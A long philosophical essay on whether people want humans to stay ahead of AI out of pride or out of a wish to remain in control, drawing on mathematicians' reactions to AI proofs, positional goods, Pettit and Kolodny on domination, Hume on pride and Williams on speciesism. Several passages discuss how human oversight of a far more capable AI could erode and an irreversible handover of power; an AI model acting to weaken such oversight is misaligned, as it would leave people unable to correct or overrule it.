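Mathematicians wrote more about purpose than about rank. Aaronson expects that if he ever proves another theorem, it will be for enjoyment or edification, not because anybody needs him to. According to a post collected by Planet Musings, competitive mathematicians will never again be the best at what they did, and those who only wanted something of their own may now see a stranger with an AI take up their problem on a whim and leave them far behind.

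People can lose this sense of purpose without their pride being hurt. In *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, an essay from before the 2026 results, Venkatesh writes that mathematicians experience their work as intrinsically meaningful, with little need for external validation. But he recalls building an elaborate theory with a co-author because they needed to know whether a single number was positive or negative. They enjoyed the work and he likes the theory, but he says they wouldn't have made the effort if a machine could have given them the answer.

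Arpan Sadhukhan, a postdoctoral researcher in India, writes in *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he enjoys discovering an idea even when others already know it, and is happier still if it seems to be new. Machines don't affect the first pleasure but make the second much rarer. The second pleasure depends on priority only in the sense that nobody has found the idea yet, so another mathematician could spoil it as thoroughly as an AI.

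Younger researchers also worry about jobs. Avigad (2026), in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, writes that the future feels "dangerously uncertain" to students and people early in their careers. Aaronson no longer knows what to tell his graduate students about careers. Reingold (2026), in *Speeding Up the Process of Mourning*, says junior mathematicians may take their time mourning, but he tells senior colleagues, himself included, to snap out of it.

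If lost rank were the main cause of distress, senior mathematicians should be suffering most, since they had the most rank to lose. The particular concern for junior mathematicians, who unlike them don't have tenure, suggests that much of the distress is about making a living, although professors may find it easier to express sympathy for their students than for themselves.

### Delight and indifference

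Some of the same people are delighted. Yuen is in awe and looks forward to learning more from AI. Moshkovitz imagined a future that would be heavenly for people with creative ideas that AI could help check and carry out. Bill Gasarch, a computer scientist, has always asked for help with problems early, perhaps too early, which he attributed to having more curiosity than ego. In *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, Gasarch (2026) recalls fearing that everybody would end up like him because help was so easy to get.

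It is harder to tell whether pride explains the views of his co-blogger, Lance Fortnow. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow predicts that he won't live to see a proof that settles P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. He compares using language models to attempt it to getting many cavemen to work together to reach the moon. Fortnow doesn't expect a human to succeed either, and he would love to be wrong, so it is hard to read his prediction as denial driven by pride. He'd even prefer the answer that would make difficult problems easy for everyone, because it would bring the benefits of AI without the harm he fears, that the models "might rise up against us".

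Aaronson has a similar worry. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), he says he feels thirsty, not sad, after another run of AI proofs, and he prays for a world he and his children will be glad to live in.

Others have carried on much as before. The University of Edinburgh quotes a mathematician who compares his ideas to children. He doesn't want AI to educate his children, so he thinks his ideas through without it. Aaronson's son may represent the next stage of indifference. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) writes that when his son heard the news about the Riemann hypothesis, he said he wasn't even surprised.

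### Doing it anyway

Moshkovitz spent most of the weeks after the October release trying to understand the proof of a conjecture she had been trying to prove herself. She worked with several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture, and with one of OpenAI's own models. By the end of October she had given two talks on the proof in Berkeley and agreed to repeat them in Texas. She could no longer be the first to prove the conjecture, and the computer-checked proof had left little doubt that it was true. She may have wanted to be the first to explain the proof, but she seems mostly to have wanted to know how it worked.

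Many mathematicians now call this kind of understanding the real aim of their subject. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede go further and define a proof as something that gives humans insight, which excludes the machine's 17 million lines. Redefining "proof" this way does look like a convenient change of standard after losing, but the emphasis on understanding is older than the defeat. Collas (2026) quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who wrote in 1994, when no machine was close to overtaking him, that what mathematicians produce is human understanding.

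Three theorists, Pravesh Kothari, Raghu Meka and Prasad Raghavendra, imagined on Aaronson's blog that somebody in 1965 had built a machine that could determine, at the press of a button, whether any given problem had a fast algorithm. People would still have asked why some problems had fast algorithms and others didn't. The three admit that their generation mainly solved problems, and that AI may also learn to produce the definitions and theories they now want to concentrate on. If an AI could explain everything as well as they can, people would still want to understand, since nobody can understand a thing for someone else, but they might no longer want to be the ones who explain things to others.

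Some mathematicians also want to decide what mathematics is about. An advisory group of mathematicians that had discussed the October release with OpenAI wrote that research can't consist only of understanding what AI labs produce, and that mathematicians must be able to formulate their own questions. This is a small version of the wish for human authorship, and it comes from people in a field where machines had just taken the lead. But it is partly aimed at other humans, because the group was worried about companies choosing problems to show off their systems. A mathematician could object to that however capable the systems were.

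### Why a civilization is not a chess club

In all three fields, people lost rank but kept authorship of at least their own work. Kasparov still chose his own moves when Deep Blue beat him. These cases show that people can still want to do something after losing first place at it, but they are much weaker evidence of how people react when a machine starts making their decisions.

Correspondence chess is a slightly closer parallel to AI authorship. Its international federation lets players consult computers, and most top-level games now end in draws because the computers make so few mistakes. Far more people play chess without a computer's help, even though their moves are worse. Perhaps they like choosing their own moves, though they may also just dislike games that take a year.

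The people who minded most are also the most likely to have left. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 mathematicians care mainly about being first, and that half of them quit while everyone else stays. Anyone who surveys the remaining 900 will find that 11% care mainly about being first, compared with 20% of the original group. People asked Lee why he retired because he is famous, but a graduate student who leaves for a job at a bank is unlikely to be interviewed. Not everyone who leaves is hurt. Aaronson, for example, praises a physicist who gave up his field to work on making AI safe. Mathematicians had also had only a few months in 2026 to decide whether to stay, and those who write blogs may not be typical.

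Chess and Go players can also keep machines out. An arbiter disqualifies anyone who consults a program during a tournament, and the title of world champion still goes to a human. Rado's Radical Reflections points out that mathematics has no such protection, because if it is a sport, AI is the ultimate doping and nobody can ban it. Mathematicians could have a separate league for human proofs, but once a machine has proved a theorem, it is no longer an open problem for anyone. Countries would be in a worse position than mathematicians. If a country handed its economy or army to an AI and did better as a result, no arbiter would disqualify it, and its neighbours might feel forced to follow even if their citizens would much rather decide for themselves.

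The stakes also differ. A chess player who insists on finding her own moves loses a few games and harms nobody else, but people may die if a government insists on making its own decisions. Some people who are content to play chess worse than a machine might therefore want a machine to make the government's decisions.

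## Wanting to be first and wanting to steer

Mathematicians lost first place to machines in 2026, but some still wanted to choose their own questions. Similarly, someone who says humanity should remain the leading agent could mean that people should be the cleverest or that they should be in charge. These wishes are easy to confuse because only one party can hold either position.

### Goods that not everyone can have

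The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) but never clearly defined it. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs what he meant: a scarce good whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, such as an Old Master painting, access to the seashore or a leadership job. Economic growth can't provide these goods to everyone the way it can provide washing machines. Most philosophers now follow Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, who in 2006 called a good positional if its value to the people who have it depends on how much of it they have compared with others. Education is one of their examples, since a degree helps a job applicant less when other applicants have better ones.

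First place in intelligence is a positional good, and so is the final say over civilization, because people and an AI can't both have it. Tyssedal points out that people will compete for goods in fixed supply even if nobody cares about status. Two families may bid against each other for the same house by the sea just because they both like swimming. So even if human authorship is a positional good, people may want it for reasons that have nothing to do with pride.

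In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 staff and students at Harvard's School of Public Health whether they would rather have more of something than other people or more in absolute terms. For instance, respondents could earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with the same prices in both cases. About half chose the smaller income. They also answered similar questions about other goods. According to *Mea Culpa*, a blog post on this research, intelligence and physical attractiveness were among the most positional goods, meaning those for which people cared most about having more than others, and vacation time was the least positional. In a 2005 survey by the same researchers, health and safety were among the least positional.

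Respondents may have wanted to be cleverer than others out of vanity, but cleverness also helps people compete for jobs, whereas a two-week holiday is just as restful if the neighbours get a month. The respondents were also comparing themselves with other people, and someone who would hate to be the least intelligent person in the office may not mind a computer being more intelligent than they are.

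A version of the question for AI could offer two worlds:

- Humans score 100 on some measure of ability, and AI scores 50.
- Humans score 150, and AI scores 300.

Suppose people score 100 and AI scores 50 in one world, while people score 150 and AI scores 300 in another. Someone who cares only about position would choose the first world, while someone who cares only about what people can do would choose the second. Most people probably care about both. Suppose a person values each world at *h* − *ka*, where *h* is the human score, *a* is the AI's score, and *k* is how much a point of AI ability bothers her compared with how much a point of human ability pleases her. The worlds are then worth 100 − 50*k* and 150 − 300*k* to her, so she prefers the first if *k* is more than 0.2.

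Her choice tells us roughly how much the AI's ability bothers her, but not why.

### Relative strength without vanity

Suppose humans and AI share control over the future in proportion to their ability. If humans have an ability of 10 and AI has 1, humans hold 10/11 of the control, or about 91%. If AI improves to 90, humans hold only 10%, even though their own ability hasn't changed.

By the same formula, humans hold 67% of the control in the world where AI scores 50 and 33% in the world where it scores 300. So someone who cares only about control will make the same choice as someone who cares only about being first.

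Political scientists have similarly debated whether countries want to gain as much as possible or to gain more than their rivals. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, used a simple game-theoretic model to link the concern with rivals to the constraints countries face rather than to what they fundamentally want. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point (2024)* explains that, in Powell's view, caring about relative gains results from how secure a country is. A government has good reason to watch its neighbour's economy if the neighbour might spend the proceeds on an invasion, but the Dutch presumably don't worry much when Belgium's economy grows. If people want to be stronger than AI for the same kind of reason, they should care much less about its strength once it can't use that strength against them.

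The control-share formula holds only if AI uses all of its ability for its own ends. If humans firmly direct a fraction *f* of that ability, their share becomes (*h* + *fa*)/(*h* + *a*). With *h* at 10, *a* at 90 and *f* at 0.9, this is (10 + 81)/100, again 91%. Someone who wanted humans to be stronger for the sake of control should be as satisfied with this arrangement as with the feeble AI, while someone who wanted humans to be first should still be unhappy.

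But as an AI pulls further ahead of people, they may find it hard to keep directing so much of what it can do. Rost compares the problem with the oversight of central banks, which know more about monetary policy than legislators do. Legislators can still see whether inflation is on target, question the bankers, replace them and change the bank's mandate. These checks work only if legislators can judge how well the bank is doing, so a large enough gap in ability could weaken all of them at once. Rost also expects legislators to hand a successful AI one new field after another, by democratic vote each time.

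If Rost is right, *f* will tend to fall as *a* rises, so even a person with no vanity would have a reason to want AI not to get too far ahead.

### Five meanings of "leading"

The wish that humanity should remain the leading agent has at least five possible meanings:

- **To be the best:** no other agent is cleverer than humans are.
- **To be recognized as equals:** no other agent treats humans as beneath it.
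- **Not to be under unchecked power:** no other agent can interfere with people's important choices whenever it likes.
- **To decide humanity's own course:** people set civilization's direction and can change it later.
- **To have made a real contribution:** human effort has made a difference to how things turn out.

Philip Pettit has worked out the idea of freedom from unchecked power most fully. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) gives the example of an employer who could fire employees for their political opinions but lets them say what they like at election time. They speak only by his permission, so Pettit doesn't consider them free, even if they don't know about his power.

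Recognition is different because it depends on how the parties treat each other. Pettit contrasts his view with that of the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who thinks one person is subordinate to another only if the difference in power shows up in what they do or feel, for instance when the weaker person defers. A tactful AI could therefore do a lot to make people feel like equals, but its tact would not limit its power.

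The four cases that separate rank from authorship show where these wishes conflict.

If nobody builds superintelligence, humans remain the cleverest species, but their other wishes, such as steering the future, may or may not come true. Humanity can decide its own course even when most people have little say in it. A Russian serf in 1800, for example, belonged to the cleverest species but had a master and no vote.

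In the arms race that no nation wanted, humans still rank first, but they no longer decide their own course. It is less clear that anyone has unchecked power over them. On Pettit's account only an agent can dominate people, so the race itself doesn't, though a large state may dominate a small neighbour. Weapons engineers do contribute, but to something none of them wanted.

More surprisingly, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue in *Rule by Automation* that replacing officials with automated systems no cleverer than clerks can make people freer. A police officer who may search anyone he reasonably suspects has some discretion, so people have reason to be nice to him. Nobody needs to be nice to a red-light camera, because it has no will or moods. Sparks and Jayaram want citizens to have equal influence over the rules and to be able to contest the decisions. If citizens lost that influence and nobody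 else gained it, someone who wants people to decide their own course would have a great deal to object to, but someone who minds only being subject to another person's choices might still have little.

Their argument doesn't cover an AI that makes its own plans. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably pursue a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representation of the world. An AI that ran a country would surely qualify as an agent.

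When a cleverer AI works under human direction, people lose first place but can keep nearly everything else. They decide their own course, and the AI has no unchecked power as long as they really can overrule it. They can also be its equals by what Pettit calls the eyeball test, which people pass if they can look each other in the eye without reason to fear or defer to the other's power. Most of us can do this with a cleverer neighbour. Their contribution is more doubtful, because a scientist who only chooses the question may feel that she hasn't done much. There is also a new danger that whoever directs the AI will use it to dominate everyone else.

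In the "God" version, people are neither the best nor in charge. They chose to hand over power and can't take it back. Like Rost, Sparrow (2023) thinks in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that the AI's kindness wouldn't make them free. Citizens can check a government partly because they could overthrow it, but they couldn't overthrow a superintelligence. He expects people to try to please it, much as cats and dogs try to please their owners. However, someone who only wants humanity to have made a real contribution might be content, since humans built the AI, just as a founder can still be proud of a company she has sold.

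| | No superintelligence | Unwanted arms race | Cleverer AI under human direction | "God" version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To be the best | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| To be recognized as equals | Possible | Possible | Possible | Doubtful, even if the AI is polite |
| Not to be under unchecked power | Possible | Possible | Yes, while people can overrule the AI | No |
| To decide humanity's own course | Possible | No | Yes | No, after the handover |
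| To have made a real contribution | Yes | Yes, but to something unwanted | Partly | Only in the past |

People may want something other than freedom from unchecked power. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects to Sparrow that God, as many philosophers conceive of him, is more powerful than any AI and equally impossible to overthrow. If it is bad to be under a friendly AI's power, it should also be bad for God to exist, yet many people hope that he does. Some critics of religion would accept that conclusion. But a believer who is happy for God to rule her and doesn't want an AI to can't simply be objecting to unchecked power or to having a superior, since God outranks her by more than any AI would. She probably trusts God's goodness more than the AI's.

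### Whether the other meanings are excuses

A defender of the pride explanation can treat freedom and self-government as respectable excuses for wanting to be first, and Kolodny's work seems to support this. In *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2023) argues that a concern to avoid inferiority drives our political thinking far more than philosophers recognize. According to Wilson's (2024) review of the book, Kolodny thinks this concern explains our anxiety about being under other people's power better than Pettit's theory does. Kolodny also suggests that we inherited our distaste for subordination from the pecking orders of other social animals. Someone who objects to an AI's unchecked power may just be expressing that inherited distaste.

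But inferiority in Kolodny's sense, as Wilson explains, means having less power, authority or "regard" (favourable treatment such as respect and courtesy), not less intelligence. A clever clerk can therefore be inferior to a stupid manager. Inferiority is also less objectionable when it is brief, easy to escape or limited to one area of life. People can close a chess program whenever they like, so even if its superiority were the relevant kind, it would be among the least objectionable forms.

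In Kolodny (2022), in *Towards an Analysis of Social Hierarchy*, the objectionable relation is inferiority to "another natural individual". Pettit reports that Kolodny considers it a kind of category mistake to rank a person below a collective body such as a state. An AI isn't a natural individual either. If Kolodny's theory covered everything people dislike about being ruled, they would have no complaint about ranking below an AI, though they might still object to ranking below its owners. A defender of the pride explanation who relies on Kolodny would therefore have to extend his theory to machines.

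Pettit also rejects Kolodny's diagnosis. In his view, people who have a master object mainly to being vulnerable to his power, and less to ranking below him. Slavery and caste can't settle the disagreement, because they are wrong for several reasons. The "God" version can't either, because in it people lose rank and authorship together.

### What people would choose

If a man says he wants a large car because it is safer, but loses interest when the dealer shows him a safer small car, he probably wanted the large car for another reason. People who say that humans must stay ahead of AI to stay in control could similarly be offered a way to stay in control without staying ahead.

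The offer would be an AI that is much cleverer than people but under firm human direction. Wilson describes three kinds of control that Kolodny thinks citizens need over officials, which can help define "firm". Citizens must be able to decide who holds office, overrule officials' decisions, and give instructions that officials follow. Similarly, people would be able to replace the AI, reverse what it did and set its goals. Someone who values being ahead only as a means to control should accept such an AI, so anyone who still refuses may value being ahead for its own sake.

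She may also refuse because she doesn't believe the control would last, and Rost's argument suggests that this would be reasonable. A researcher should therefore ask her how likely it is that people could still overrule the AI in fifty years. If she says it is almost certain and refuses anyway, her objection is probably not about control. (She may still have practical reasons, such as keeping her job, so the offer should guarantee those too.)

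Another test is to offer people rank without control, such as a brain implant that would make everyone cleverer than any AI, on the condition that an AI keeps running the world and nobody can remove it. Someone who mainly wants humans to be first should find this attractive, while someone who wants humans to steer should think it doesn't address her objection, unless she expects cleverer people to find a way around the condition.

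Suppose instead that people already have firm control of an AI more capable than they are, and engineers could halve its capability. This would make nobody safer or freer, and fewer patients would be cured. Someone who wants first place for its own sake would still have a reason to support the change, because people can gain rank by making a rival worse, but someone who wants only control would not.

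The timing of people's objections would also help separate the two motives. With human ability at 10, an AI that improves from 9 to 11 takes first place, but by the simple control-share formula the human share falls only from 53% to 48%. As the AI improves further, from 11 to 90, the human share falls from 48% to 10%, although humans are second throughout. People who care about being first should therefore be most upset when the AI overtakes them, while people who care about control should be more upset later. A gradual rise in objections wouldn't rule out pride, because losing by a wide margin may hurt more. But a sudden jump at the moment of overtaking would be hard to explain by a concern for control.

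Many people probably want humans to be both first and in control, and researchers could measure how much they would pay for each. If someone would give up 2% of her income to keep humans the cleverest and 20% to keep them in charge, she has some pride but cares much more about control, so it would be unfair to describe her as defending her pride.

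## Whether pride in being human is fitting or a vice

Someone who admits wanting humans to stay first, and not only in charge, may have nothing to be embarrassed about. People who explain resistance to AI authorship as wounded pride usually assume that pride in the species is foolish. To judge that assumption, we need to ask whether humanity warrants the pride and whether the pride is good to feel, and the answers can differ.

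An emotion is fitting if its object has the features that the emotion presents it as having. Fear, for example, fits a bear but not a bearskin rug. The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson warned in 2000 against confusing the claim that an emotion is unfitting with other objections to it. *The Rational Appropriateness of Group-Based Pride* (Salmela and Sullivan, 2022) gives the example of a funeral, where it may be rude to be amused by something even if it is funny. Likewise, whether pride in being human is fitting is a separate question from whether it makes people unpleasant or does them good.

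### What pride requires

In the part of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that opens with *Division of the Subject*, David Hume separates what pride is about, which is always oneself, from what causes it, which can be anything from courage to clothes. The cause has to be valuable and connected to the proud person. A man who is vain about his beautiful house would not be vain about an ugly one, or about a beautiful house that belonged to a stranger.

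Hume adds in *Limitations of this system* that the connection must be close. Everyone at a feast can enjoy the food, but normally only the host is proud of it. The cause must also be unique to the proud person, or at least shared with few others. People are delighted to recover from a long illness, but they seldom boast of being healthy, because so many others are healthy too.

If pride depends on what sets a person apart, being human is a poor thing to be proud of, since more than eight billion people can say the same. Anyone proud of it must be comparing humans with something else. Hume noticed a similar pattern among travellers who came home and criticised their own country. Everyone around them shared their nationality but few had been abroad, so their travels set them apart more than their nationality did. AI could therefore make people prouder of being human by giving them something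 nonhuman that talks to compare themselves with.

Hume was describing what makes people proud, though, not what makes their pride fitting. Plenty of parents are proud of raising their children, which billions of others have also done, and it would be strange to tell them their pride was mistaken. So pride in human abilities may be fitting even if it doesn't depend on a comparison, though pride in rank does depend on one.

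### Looking down and looking up

In his essay *Of the Dignity or Meanness of Human Nature*, Hume argued that people who disagree about humanity's worth are often comparing it with different things. People call a dog big and a horse small even when the two are the same size, because they compare each with others of its kind. Humans likewise look magnificent beside animals and contemptible beside a perfectly wise being. Hume thought that humans fall much further short of perfect wisdom than animals fall short of humans, but that the gap between humans and animals is still very large and seems trivial only in comparison with the first.

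A machine that outthinks people doesn't make them any more like dogs. Hume's examples of human excellence include studying the planets and learning from mistakes, and people can still do both after a machine does them better.

In *Essay on Man, Epistle II*, written in the 1730s, the poet Alexander Pope imagined superior beings so impressed by a mortal's grasp of nature that they "showed a Newton as we show an ape". Immanuel Kant quoted these lines in 1755, in a book on the origin of the solar system. He thought that most planets had inhabitants, and that those farther from the sun had finer bodies and so quicker minds. Humans were in the middle, and Kant expected them to envy the inhabitants of Saturn and feel better when they compared themselves with those of Venus.

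Kant also retold a satire in which the lice on a beggar's head believe that the head is an immense globe and that they are the masterpieces of creation. Then a learned louse discovers a nobleman's head. Kant thought humans flattered themselves in much the same way.

By 1798 Kant worried instead that we can't describe what is characteristic of humans as rational beings on Earth, because we would have to compare them with rational beings from elsewhere and have never met any, a remark Clark (2001) quotes in *Kant's Aliens*. According to Clark, Kant more often treated this solitude as ennobling. But being the most rational species we know of is weak grounds for pride when we know of no other rational species.

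Hume's *Of greatness of mind* suggests why Pope and Kant could write cheerfully about minds far above their own. A man who idly imagines somebody much better than himself isn't mortified, because he knows he has made it up. People do think less of themselves in the presence of a real genius, although most end up feeling respect and only some feel envy or hatred. Being outthought by an AI could therefore hurt people who were never troubled by the imaginary inhabitants of Saturn.

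How much wounded pride hurts doesn't show whether the pride was fitting. Pride in being the cleverest of all *possible* minds was never fitting, as readers of Alexander Pope could have worked out. But humans were the cleverest species on Earth for a long time, so pride in that was fitting, and it stops being so only when machines become cleverer.

### Taking credit for Newton

Hardly anyone alive has discovered a law of nature, so people who are proud of humanity's discoveries are mostly proud of what others did. Several philosophers hold that pride is fitting only when it is about a person's own actions. They regard pride in anything else as basking in reflected glory, a phrase psychologists use for people who attach themselves to winners. Salmela and Sullivan's most extreme example is pride in having been a customer of Sean Connery when he was a milkman in Edinburgh.

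The philosopher Michael Brady considers this view too strict. He thinks people who build their lives around ideals that others carry out can be truly proud when those others succeed, as devoted football supporters can when their team wins. Salmela and Sullivan agree, provided that the pride belongs to a wider pattern of feeling. Someone who cares about what a group stands for should also be afraid when it is in danger, angry at whoever threatens it and relieved when the danger passes. By this test, a woman who is proud that humans eradicated smallpox should worry when vaccination rates fall. It also seems fair to expect her to feel some shame about the slave trade, because otherwise she is identifying only with the humans she admires, such as Newton.

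National pride works in a similar way. When fans say "we are proud that we won", the first "we" means the people watching and the second means the players. Salmela and Sullivan accept that such pride can be appropriate, but they think it should be less intense than the players' own, because the fans can't literally take credit. A member of the human species has an even looser connection to most of its achievements. A nation's citizens have at least some institutions in common, whereas humanity as a whole has seldom committed itself to doing anything. (The campaign against smallpox is one of the exceptions.)

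Salmela and Sullivan also doubt that belonging to a group is in itself something to be proud of. They argue that people in pride marches by sexual minorities are also proud of a long struggle against repression, which is an achievement, so the marches aren't a counterexample. Nobody struggled to be born human, and as Darwin conceded, humans didn't rise above the other animals by their own efforts. People can take credit only for what they did with the brain they evolved, such as inventing writing.

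### Pride after being overtaken

In May 1954, Roger Bannister became the first person to run a mile in under four minutes. John Landy broke his record 46 days later. Bannister could no longer be proud of being the fastest, but he had as much reason as before to be proud of his run.

Hume's account helps to explain the difference. Another of his conditions for pride is that its cause should last, since people get little pride from what they expect to lose. A runner who loses a record has still run the race. Being the cleverest species may turn out to have been like holding the record, a position that humans could lose.

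We judge an achievement partly by how hard it was for whoever did it, so a past proof needn't deserve less pride now that a machine can find one in a few hours. We don't think less of the people who built the pyramids now that we have cranes. Machines are a greater threat to pride in future work. A chemist who spends ten years finding a drug that an AI would have found a week later has still done something difficult, but she has done less good than she would have done in 1990, and her pride may have rested partly on the good she did.

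Salmela and Sullivan argue that it isn't sensible to value status for its own sake, because status depends on the values people serve to earn it. A mathematician who wants to hold machines back so that humans stay ahead seems to care more about the ranking than about mathematics.

Salmela and Sullivan contrast group pride with what they call group hubris, which is close to the collective narcissism that psychologists measure. A proud group celebrates a particular success, whereas a hubristic group treats the success as evidence of its general greatness and looks down on others. For example, New Zealanders could reasonably be proud of how they handled Covid-19, but it would be hubristic to conclude that they were superior to every other nation in other matters too. Hubristic groups are also poorly prepared for loss. Salmela and Sullivan cite the anger and shame that can follow the loss of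 an empire, as in Britain.

Hubris has been called inappropriate because it is arrogant and contemptuous. That is partly an objection to how it makes people behave, like the objection to laughing at a funeral. Whether hubris is also *unfitting* depends on whether its claim of superiority is true. Humans are better than cows at reasoning, but it is a mistake to infer from this that humans are better in every way, or that what happens to cows doesn't matter.

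### Pride as a sin and as a vice

Augustine gave the classic Christian case against pride in *The City of God*, in the early fifth century. He considered pride the beginning of sin, because in pride the soul turns away from God and tries to be its own foundation. On this account, pride needn't involve overestimating one's abilities. The devil, for example, held a very high rank as an angel, and he fell because he wanted to be his own master.

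Augustine's complaint therefore applies more directly to wanting human authorship than to wanting first place. But his complaint is about disobedience to God, and an AI doesn't obviously share God's right to be obeyed. Augustine also thought that proud people wanted to rule over their equals in God's place, and he attacked the worship of gods that people had made for themselves, so he might well have considered AI authorship more impious than human authorship.

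Recent philosophers describe the vice without relying on God. Robin Dillon distinguishes looking down on other people from claiming an authority one doesn't have, for instance by treating one's own wishes as if they settled what is true or right. Someone can claim such authority without comparing himself with anyone. Alessandra Tanesini similarly distinguishes haughty people, who feel good about themselves by putting others down, from arrogant people, who refuse to answer to others for what they say. For Tanesini, a humble person is modest about her strengths and accepts her limitations, but needn't think of herself as inferior.

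Humility requires people to consider the advice of an AI that may be better informed than they are, but it doesn't require them to follow it. A finance minister who won't read an AI's forecast because he thinks no machine can teach him economics is arrogant in Tanesini's sense. He isn't arrogant if he reads it, takes the AI's objections seriously and then lets parliament decide, even if parliament doesn't follow the AI's advice.

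People who favour AI authorship can be arrogant too. An engineer who put an AI in charge of everyone's affairs without asking them would be claiming a great deal of authority, even if he spoke humbly about human intelligence.

Hume thought some pride was a virtue. Too much of it makes other people uncomfortable, but a person who doesn't know her own abilities can't use them, and he thought it better to overrate oneself a little than to underrate oneself. A sensible man, he wrote, is pleased with himself without comparing himself to anyone else, while a fool always has to find somebody more foolish. Someone whose pride in humanity depends on chatbots making silly mistakes is relying on the same kind of comparison as the fool.

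Pride can also improve people's behaviour. In his essay, Hume argued that a man with a high opinion of his rank in creation will try to live up to it. He added that the emperor Nero was as vain about driving a chariot as Trajan was about governing justly. Pride in being human could make people more careful with their power if they were proud of human decency. But people have also used a high opinion of human rank as an excuse for treating animals badly.

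### Speciesism and loyalty

The charge that this is a prejudice goes back to the 1970s, when Richard Ryder's word "speciesism" came into use. *Science and Speciesism* gives the definition that the philosopher Peter Singer popularised, a bias in favour of the interests of one's own species and against those of others. Singer holds that comparable interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them, so the same pain matters equally in a pig and a child.

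Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests does not require equal treatment. Pigs have no interest in voting, so a farmer doesn't wrong them by denying them a vote. An AI might be able to vote very well, but people would violate the principle only if the AI had interests that they were ignoring.

Bernard Williams replied to Singer in *The Human Prejudice*, published posthumously in 2006. He agreed that humans have no special importance to the universe, but he argued that they aren't unimportant to it either, because the universe has no point of view from which anything could be important or unimportant. He thought humans are important to *us*, and that people who favour humans needn't be claiming anything more.

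Singer would say that "she's one of us" is no better a reason than "he's white". Williams thought the two worked differently. When racists had to justify themselves, they seldom relied on race alone and instead made false claims about intelligence or character. But if we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking whether they are clever or self-aware. Williams also asked why self-awareness and rationality should count morally if being human doesn't. To say that the world is simply better for containing rational beings would bring back the cosmic importance that everyone had agreed to give up.

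Williams's last argument is the closest to the case of AI. He imagined aliens who are kind, reasonable and much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They find that human self-assertion causes trouble, so they propose to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some people would collaborate and others would resist under a banner such as "Defend humanity". Williams compared the resisters to Basques defending their identity. They act out of loyalty and needn't think that humans are better than the aliens, who in his story are clearly better at government.

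Williams then imagined a harsher judgment, in which the aliens concluded after careful and impartial study that this part of the universe would never improve until humans were gone. He doubted that the collaborators could rule out that their reluctance to agree was just another prejudice. He wrote that the only question left would be "Which side are you on?"

Singer answered that people ask this question in wars and ethnic conflicts to make any doubt about the struggle look like treason. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau defends Williams and sets out further objections from the philosopher Julian Savulescu, including that Williams underestimates how much speciesism resembles racism and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. A set of teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, points out that if favouring humans is a form of group loyalty, we still have to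 ask which group loyalties are acceptable. The notes add that a human who sides with animals is also judging from a human point of view, so critics of speciesism don't need a cosmic one.

These objections are serious. A racist who dropped his false claims and said only that white people mattered more to him would be no better, so a loyalty doesn't become acceptable just because no bad reasons are offered for it. People can also object to human extermination without any loyalty to the species, because an impartial judge would count people's interest in staying alive.

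Williams could answer that he never said every loyalty was good. He accepted that people could argue about the merits of group loyalty, and that movements based on it often lie and turn violent. He also pointed out that oppressed people can ask us to justify ourselves, whereas animals can't. This makes his defence harder to extend to AI, which can argue back. He said that anyone who thought the only issue with his aliens was how we should treat them would have seriously underestimated the problem. We might owe a sufficiently sophisticated AI an explanation of why we wanted to govern ourselves, but that wouldn't oblige us to obey it.

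Whether a loyalty is a vice also depends on what it leads people to do. A parent who rescues her own child first is behaving normally, but she may not steal another child's medicine. Self-government is usually more like the rescue than the theft. A country that declines foreign rule doesn't wrong the foreigners, even if they would have run it better. Similarly, humans who declined to be ruled by an AI would wrong it only if the refusal harmed some interest of the AI's own.

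### What these attitudes can support

Pride in particular achievements can be fitting and needn't be a vice, but it gives people little reason to want human authorship of the future. Inventing vaccines, for example, doesn't entitle anyone to govern. Pride in abolishing slavery or building a working parliament comes closer to giving such a reason, because people who are proud of these things are likely to want to keep governing themselves.

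Loyalty to humans doesn't depend on humans being superior, so it can survive any loss of rank. But loyal people could disagree about who should be in charge. A mother devoted to her family may hire a trustee to manage its money, and someone devoted to humanity may think an AI would look after it best. In Williams's story, loyalty was a reason to oppose alien rule largely because the aliens wanted to change what humans were like.

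Contempt for other minds is the least defensible attitude, and the reasoning behind it can also be turned against humans. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked people who claim the right to eat less intelligent animals whether visitors from space would have the right to eat them, if the visitors were cleverer by the same margin. Anyone who thinks that humans may run the planet because they are the cleverest beings on it faces the same problem, because that argument would favour a cleverer machine.

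Williams saw that a meat-eater could reply that what matters is how much an animal understands, not how far it falls behind us. A defender of human authorship could similarly say that people understand enough to run their own affairs. If that is true now, it will still be true when machines are a thousand times cleverer, unless those affairs become too complicated for people to follow.

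## Whether a value that began in status-seeking can be justified

Human authorship of the future is hardest to defend if people want it only because they want their species to have high status, though the experiments and surveys suggest that pride is at most part of the cause. Philosophers have closely studied whether a value's origins can undermine its justification, mostly in debates about evolution and morality.

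### The debunking argument

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the general form. Applied to human authorship, it goes like this:

1. People believe that human authorship is worth having because they seek status for their species.
2. Status-seeking does not track what is worth having.
3. Therefore, people are not justified in believing that human authorship is worth having.

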